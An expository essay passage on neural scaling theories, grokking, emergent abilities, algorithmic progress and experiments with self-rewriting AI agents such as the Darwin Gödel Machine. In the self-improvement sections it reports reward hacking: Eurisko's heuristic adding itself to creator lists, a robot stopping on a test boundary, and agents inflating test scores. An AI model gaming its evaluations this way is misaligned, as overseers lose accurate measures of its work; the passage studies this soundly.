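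A rival explanation comes from *superposition*, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A network that represents each token with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. It can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, but the features then interfere with one another. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference.

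Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, built a small model with an adjustable amount of superposition. When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When it was strong, the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition, and their loss fell at nearly this rate. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss should fall as N^(−1/3), which is close to the exponent of 0.34 that DeepMind found.

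An older theory, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, derives the exponent from the geometry of the data. It treats a network as fitting a smooth surface over the data by dividing the data into N small regions. If the data vary in d independent ways, the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d), and for a common type of fit the loss shrinks as the fourth power of that width, N^(−4/d). In small networks trained to imitate other networks, where the researchers could choose d, the exponents were close to 4/d. For language, d is much harder to measure. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 would require d to be about 53.

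Like the rival accounts of why mental test scores correlate, these theories all produce the pattern they were meant to explain. They differ on what would happen if someone changed how often each skill is needed. The exponent should change if Michaud's theory is right, but hardly move if networks are in strong superposition. The superposition researchers have run this test in their small model, but they had built the mechanism into it. A convincing test on language would require training large models on text with deliberately altered frequencies. Superposition currently has the better evidence, because it gives a specific exponent without taking it from the data, but both causes could operate in the same network.

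### A sudden jump traced to a circuit

Some changes in neural networks are abrupt. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described training small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. One network memorised the entries it saw in fewer than a thousand steps, but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Nearly a million steps later it got those right too. The researchers named this delayed and rather sudden generalisation *grokking*.

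Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network computes its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the computations a trained network performs. Their network learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums.

The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. It represents a and b by sines and cosines, combines these by the ordinary rules of trigonometry, and gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

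cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single term would separate neighbouring answers poorly, because with k = 1 an answer wrong by one still gets 0.998. The network therefore used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer wrong by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by intervening on the network. It failed when they removed the five frequencies, and did slightly better than before when they removed everything else. They also found that the circuit grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while performance on unseen sums barely changed. The sudden jump in performance came afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay is a routine part of training that shrinks weights which do too little to reduce the error.

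This is about as complete a local mechanism as anyone has found in a trained network, but it does not explain grokking in general. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with a slightly different design learn the same sums by a different method. An explanation of why grokking happens in both kinds of network must rest on something they share.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered such an account the same year. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general method once the training set exceeds some critical size. They predicted that if a network that has already generalised continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorising and lose its ability on unseen sums. Their experiment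 confirmed this. The account does not involve sines or angles, yet it passed a riskier test than most theories in this field have faced. It does depend on knowing that two kinds of circuit compete inside the network.

### A jump that depended on the measure

Large language models also seemed to gain some abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If the loss improves smoothly and abilities do not, the loss does not reliably predict what the next model will be able to do.

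Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, and only a completely correct answer counts.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
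| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A score that gives partial credit can rise steadily from one model to the next while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then shoots up. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps mostly became smooth. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsher score.

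This is the clearest case of the measure test, but it doesn't make the harsh score wrong. An almost correct sum is no use in a bank account, and a program with one bad token may not run. Later work also found thresholds that remain under a gentler score. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks performance stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scoring, and that models of different sizes rise above chance at about the same loss. Grokking is also a real change in how a network works, though it begins well before the score moves. A jump in a score is therefore a reason to look inside the network, or at least to try another score, before concluding that something discontinuous has happened.

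### Learning mechanics and interpretability

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe how networks change during training, mainly through coarse statistics such as the loss, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They compare it to the branches of physics that describe large numbers of particles without following each one. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws that hold for large networks, and behaviour that very different networks share.

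One of those laws concerns the step size η that training uses. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. Training therefore approaches the lowest point if λ is below 2/η and overshoots it further with each step if λ is above 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in many networks the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall. A different step size makes the curvature settle at a different level. This is a system-level law that can be used to predict the effect of changing the step size, and it holds for networks with quite different designs.

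Simon and colleagues list scaling laws among their simple empirical laws, alongside those of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm. Like scaling laws today, Snell's law was known before anyone could explain it. But Simon and colleagues require a mature theory to start from first principles and to replace its working assumptions with derivations. This goes against Loosemore's pessimism, and the solvable networks show that derivation is sometimes possible. It mostly isn't yet possible for large language models, because nobody has a good mathematical description of language to put into the equations.

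The case for mechanistic interpretability is that people often need to know about a particular network. DeepMind's formula gives the same loss for any two models with the same N and D, and it cannot show whether either has learned a general method or memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could tell the difference thousands of training passes before it showed in the test score. The weakness of the approach is scale, as its most complete success is with a one-layer network that adds numbers up to 112.

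Simon and colleagues call interpretability the biology of deep learning and their own project its physics, and they expect each to support the other. They think a first-principles account of training could give interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers have asked for something similar. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists the field's shaky concepts among its main difficulties, and researchers still use "feature" without an agreed definition. Interpretability research has also helped theorists. Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in small networks in 2022 because it made individual neurons hard to read, and three years later Liu and colleagues used the idea to explain a scaling law.

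The division of labour is sensible, provided nobody treats the physics as complete before it has been derived. Observing the same curve in many networks only shows that there is something to explain. A proof that the curve doesn't depend on the details of a network would explain why it recurs, in the same way that minimal models explain recurring behaviour in neurons.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

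Each scaling law describes a particular way of building and training models, and researchers keep improving these methods. They usually summarize the improvement with a single number, the rate at which the computing power needed for a given performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this rate, which imply that the required computing power halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is reassuring only if the same rate applies to small and large models.

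In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025) began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from a small modern model, they found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added a further factor of less than ten, which left a gap of more than two hundredfold.

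Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs, the leading language models until 2017, process text one token at a time, while transformers process many tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls with a steeper exponent, so its advantage grows with computing power.

Suppose, with invented exponents, that the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−0.10) for an old design and C^(−0.12) for a new one, and that the two losses are equal at C = 1. The old design then needs C^1.2 to match the new one at C, so the new design is about 4 times as efficient at C = 1,000 and about 16 times at C = 1,000,000. Its efficiency gain can therefore only be stated for a given scale. With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scale, most of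 it from the switch to transformers. Progress for small models had been far slower than one would infer from a single figure for all scales.

An experiment on small models fits this picture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A threefold gain each year would have given more than 700-fold. Public methods may lag behind those of the leading companies, which would explain part of the difference.

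Patel and Han argue that work on methods was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small models. They therefore warn against concluding that this work mattered little. Careful selection of text may matter less for a large model, which has spare capacity.

Past efficiency gains are hard to use for forecasting growth because computing power was rising at the same time. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10 units of computing power in 2025 and a better one with 30 units in 2026. The old methods would have needed 100 units to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10 units, the old ones might have needed 25 to match the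 result, a gain of 2.5-fold. Only the smaller figure applies to a period when software improves but computing power stays fixed.

Davidson accepts that the usual calculation overstates the gain but guesses that the error is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and computing power does not grow much in that time. This is plausible for frequent small improvements, but less so for a change like the switch to transformers, whose advantage kept growing for years. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the downscaled comparison, which would measure the error.

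### The loss record of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The figures are for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models were tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training.

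The table lists the post's values, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the typical probability of the right token that each value implies.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

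The loss fell very unevenly. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to drop quickly with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

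A scaling law with fixed constants does not predict this. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Something must have changed, such as the growth rate of computing power, the training methods or the data. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis instead of time, which would help separate the first possibility from the other two.

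The measurement might be partly responsible. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even if the model is no better or worse. But the new tokenization came well before 2026, so it could more easily have distorted the flat part of the record than produced the recent drop.

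The most ordinary explanation is a backlog of improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used the computing power it had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw criticises METR's analysis for leaving out this possibility, and treats it as the default hypothesis.

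Anthropic's record gives the backlog explanation some support. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. They think this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable. Still, a backlog at only one company would not explain a speed-up at both.

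It is also unclear how well the loss indicates ability. Two indices that combine many capability tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break in early 2026. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, described by Techkoll. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason at length before answering. Improving that skill can raise test scores while barely changing the pretraining loss. OpenAI may have relied more on such improvements before 2026 and more on pretraining since, which could have kept the trend in the indices steady.

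The earlier half of this explanation is well supported. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper made loss the standard measure of scaling, now objects that it misses much of what makes models capable. A model can also have a very high loss and still be capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

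Even as a measure of pretraining alone, the curve is hard to interpret without knowing the floor, one of four limitations that Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.15), where C is computing power, which is about the rate in the Chinchilla example. If the floor is zero, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to a 3.3-fold increase in computing power. If the floor is 0.6, the loss above it falls from 0.31 to 0.16, which corresponds to an increase of about 82-fold. Neither figure is an estimate of what happened, because the exponent for OpenAI's code is also unknown. But they show that the slope is weak evidence of the size of the underlying advance, and even weaker evidence of whether AI systems did the research behind it.

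Future models could test the backlog explanation. A company can use up two years of delayed research only once, so if gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again, unless faster growth in computing power or faster new research makes up for the exhausted backlog.

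## Programs that rewrite themselves: does improvement compound?

OpenAI's loss record cannot show how much AI systems contributed to the speed-up of 2026, because nobody can rerun the year without them. But researchers can do a similar rerun with a program that rewrites itself. They let the program run normally, then run it again with its original version making all the changes, which applies the intervention test to the feedback loop.

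### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, one of the first programs that could rewrite themselves, around 1980. It grew out of AM, which explored mathematics using 243 fixed rules of thumb, or heuristics. AM started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers and primes, but then produced little of interest. Lenat thought AM's heuristics suited sets better than numbers, so he let Eurisko revise its own heuristics as well as its concepts.

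In 1981 Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game, and it won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat had pruned its ideas between runs, and claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. Eurisko scored its heuristics by how useful they had been. One heuristic rose to the top of the scores by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics.

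Eurisko's progress faded too. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to its programming language, Lisp. A simple mathematical idea takes only a few lines of Lisp, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful idea. Changes to longer definitions mostly produced nonsense. Heuristics were longer still, so Eurisko needed a special language in which small changes to a heuristic could produce another meaningful one. Lenat later decided that such programs lacked everyday knowledge to build on, and started Cyc to supply it.

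### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Language models ease the problem that Lenat and Brown described, because the changes a model makes to a long program are usually meaningful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the new system tests each change instead.

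The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the surrounding code that gives the model tools and instructions. Only the harness changes. At the start it had two tools, one for running commands and one that could view or overwrite whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
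3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents because better ones may descend from them. An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has no children is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 50 per cent and has four. The best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

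One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The agents had learned to edit parts of files, try several solutions and choose the best.

Some of the Polyglot gain was luck, because the system had picked the best agent using 50 exercises. On the full set, that agent scored 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench figure may also be too high, because the model proposing improvements had access to the hidden tests for tasks the agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of memorised answers.

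### Holding the improver fixed

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own announcement, reports that the system improves more with more computing power. An ordinary search would too, because it could try more candidates. To distinguish compounding improvement from ordinary search, Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, testing versions of the system with one component removed or altered.

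| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, where the improver was fixed, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Ordinary search can therefore account for about three fifths of the improvement. The agents in the last row modified themselves but had no archive, and they gained almost nothing. Keeping old versions mattered more in this experiment than improving the improver.

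The remaining 11 and 10 points look like compounding, but the full system's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with the fixed improver. Part of the extra cost arose because more of the full system's agents worked. About 41 of its 80 agents could still edit code, compared with 26 in the other run, and working agents went on to longer and more expensive tests. With twice the money, the fixed improver could have tried many more changes, though its progress had already slowed.

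Even with equal spending, comparing the two runs would not show which improver is better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that the runs soon have different agents to work on. In their example, two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver worked on the first system and a later one on the second, the later one would look eight times as good, even if the two improvers were identical.

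One recommended way to test whether improvement compounds is a *swap test*. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the resulting systems on tasks not used in selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving its own code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a successor to it, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, designed around the finding that the agent with the best score may not have the best descendants.

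### An improver that can change and one that gets better

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues distinguish *structural* from *effective* recursion. Recursion is structural if a change made in one round controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if the change also produces better successors at a comparable budget, as judged by an independent assessment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's recursion is clearly structural, but its ablation does not establish whether it is effective.

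In its main run, AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, improved a research agent but not the program that proposed the rewrites. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the eight-day run, in which AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. That human-designed agent proposed every rewrite, so the run resembles the fixed-improver row of the table, even though the system's makers call it recursive self-improvement.

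The number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop with 99 useless proposals would still accept 4.2 of them on average, because luck sometimes produces a new best score. AIDE² accepted seven, four and two rewrites in its three full runs, an average of 4.3. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on these, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. On two of the four, however, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85.

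Srikanth and colleagues then ran an *ignition test*. They put the step-47 agent in charge of proposing rewrites and compared it with the human-designed agent, with three runs each from the same start. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which they consider inconclusive. They did not test the original, simpler agent in this role, so the step-47 agent may be a much better improver than the original, even if it is no better than the human-designed one.

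*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system can change its training data, its harness or its model's weights, and a set of instructions decides which to change next. After one full round, another agent revises those instructions. Chen and colleagues describe a swap test on two copies of the same system, in which the copy with the revised instructions gained 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the copy with the original ones.

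*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports total gains over five rounds of 26.2 points when the instructions were revised and 20.7 when they were not. In both cases, each round added less than the one before. The comparison leaves out the separate budget for the revisions. The agent that revises the instructions never changes, so the recursion stops with that agent.

Such tests are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test at a matched budget. One was the study by Tan and colleagues. In another, a single model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. The judge's scores rose, but results on two benchmarks that ran the code stayed flat. In a third, STOP, a program for improving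 programs worked on its own code. It became a better improver with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models.

### Do the gains carry over?

If a harness improves only on the tasks and model used to develop it, the loop has not found a general improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on this are mixed. The best agent it developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 per cent. The best agent it developed on Polyglot beat the starting agent by only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot agent with two different models, it beat the starting agent by little more than one point with each.

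A later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, but Chen and colleagues report that the resulting harness gained only 10 and 13 points on two other benchmarks. In a robotics study they cite, the loop kept accepting new skills that passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The robot had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the test counted as reaching the target, much as Eurisko's heuristic had come to collect credit.

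Self-improvement doesn't always make agents more likely to raise a test score without a matching gain in real use. Srikanth and colleagues found that the rate at which their agents did this fell from 55 to 32 per cent during the run, although the loop had not selected for a lower rate.

Extra computing power could also explain the gains. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which, at the same total budget, evolving a harness did not consistently beat giving the original agent more computing power per question.

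### Why a fixed model sets a limit

The harness determines how well an agent uses its model. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20. With the evolved harness, they scored 59.5 and 50 per cent. The original harness had limited both models, and the choice of model made more difference to the score once the harness improved.

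Suppose a model could solve at most 60 per cent of the tasks with the best possible harness, and the first agent solves 20 per cent. Three successive improvers close a quarter, a third and then a half of the remaining gap. Each improver is better than the last, but the score rises by 10 points every round. It reaches 50, with at most 10 more points to gain. An improver that always closed a quarter of the gap would reach about 43 after three rounds. Shrinking gains, as in the MetaRSI experiment, therefore don't show that an improver has stopped getting better.

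A fixed model also limits the quality of the proposals. STOP's failure with weaker models suggests a threshold. The mathematician John von Neumann had anticipated one, arguing that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that sustained self-improvement may require a system to simulate its own workings from an adequate description of itself. A coding agent can read its harness but has no such description of its model's weights. This condition may matter for a program working alone, but it seems too strict in general, because engineers have improved language models for years without knowing what most of the weights do.

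Letting the system retrain its model removes part of the limit. In the MetaRSI experiments, changing only the weights raised scores by an average of 3.9 points, changing only the harness by 6.6, and combining all the methods by 10.9. But the retraining was light, used one fairly small model, and always started from the same base. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that training a model on its own successful work cannot teach it anything that never appears in that work.

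Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that rewriting its own code does not let a program solve problems that were uncomputable with the resources it started with. The result does not limit how fast or useful the program can become.

### What would count as self-amplification

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a gain as recursive when a system achieves the same improvement with less work than the system that produced it, or a larger improvement with the same work. The MetaRSI swap test comes close to testing for this, but a single gain isn't enough to tell whether improvement will compound.

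The revised improver in that test achieved about 1.47 times the gain of the original. If each revision were 1.47 times as good as the one before, the fifth would be nearly seven times as good as the original. If the 47 per cent advantage instead halved with each revision, to about 23 per cent, then 12 and so on, no revision would ever be more than 2.3 times as good as the original.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to save the improver from each of several generations, give each one the same starting system and budget, and test the resulting systems on new tasks. Each generation's advantage over the last would have to persist after accounting for the resources used to produce the improvers. STOP comes closest, since its average performance with GPT-4 rose from one iteration to the next, but a rising score can still level off. Two studies in the audit by Chen and colleagues also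 compared improvers from several rounds on the same starting system. The later improvers did better, but neither study stated that the budgets were equal.

The improver should also beat simpler methods. In one of Lu's experiments, a program learned a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and could revise how it chose its questions. When the kind of input changed, its questions determined the answers to an average of 50 per cent of inputs during learning, compared with 9 per cent for a version that could not make such revisions. A simple method that picked the most informative question each time did better than both and needed less computation.

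### From a program to a company

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can together produce recursive improvement without any one AI rewriting itself. An AI company works this way. It can train new models from scratch, so it is not limited to what a fixed model can do, and the experiments may understate what it could achieve.

In other ways, these experiments probably make the self-improvement loop look stronger than it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, while a company needs far longer to learn whether a change in training has made a better frontier model. The starting agents were also deliberately simple. By the end, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent performed about as well on SWE-bench as the best human-designed open-source agent, so much of its gain may have come from rediscovering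 techniques engineers already knew.

Reliable tests that were easy to run also helped. Tan and colleagues counted 55 closed improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 of them tested results by running code, matching a known answer, running a simulation or reproducing a published result. A company can similarly measure a model's loss or its score on a coding test, but it is harder to check whether a new line of research is worth a year of work.

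A company could run its own swap test by giving research agents from two generations the same code, data and computing power, then comparing the models they train. The test would have to use small models to be affordable, so its result might not hold for large ones. For example, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs was much smaller at small scale.

Holding the budget equal also excludes one of the main ways a company's loop could grow. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026) describe a loop in which faster research lets a company run more AI systems as well as better ones. They think growth towards a finite-time singularity is possible in principle, but expect frictions to slow it at some unknown point. A swap test measures only whether each researcher has become better at the job, so it would miss the "labour explosion" that Ord describes, which comes from having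 more researchers.

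## Models of AI research speeding up AI research

When an AI company makes its software more efficient, it can run more AI researchers on the same computers. Economists model this growing workforce with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how human researchers improve technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to work twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β = 0, a fixed number of researchers improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β = 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

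Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δL^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means efficiency doubles r = λ/β times each time research labour doubles. Researchers call r the returns to research, and can therefore estimate it by comparing how fast efficiency and research labour have grown in the past.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If C is the computing power that runs them, then L = CA, because a lab can run twice as many systems when each needs half as much computing power. Substituting this into the equation, as Ord does, gives

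dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Both p and the ratio r = λ/β are above 1 when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2 but p is 1.25.

Kremer's model of population has much the same structure, but an AI company can start new copies of a system immediately, as long as it has the chips.

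Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether it does.

### Three links in the loop

Jones's equation with L = CA applies only when AI does all the research, but people and AI systems now share the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore divide the loop into three links. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort makes algorithms more efficient.

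Each link has an elasticity, and the elasticities along a loop multiply. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes systems 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, then 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.6 per cent to research effort. If x is this combined elasticity, research effort grows as A^x. Substituting this for L in Jones's equation gives p = 1 + λx − β, so p is above 1 when r times x is above 1.

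Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time.

To estimate the links, they start with r, which is about 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training computing power has come with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. (They express this as an elasticity of 6.5, because they define capability as e raised to the power of the score.) With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. For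 comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

By their rough estimate, AI does not yet add that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 48 per cent to research effort instead of 100 per cent, and x is about 0.56. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make engineers nearly twelve times as productive.

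The choice of capability index affects x less than one might expect. For example, if Epoch doubled every score, each doubling of efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would add half as much to research effort, so x would stay the same.

The estimate of r matters a great deal. In the table, research inputs always grow threefold a year, while the rate of efficiency growth comes from several published estimates.

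| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. However, research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could narrow the range by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

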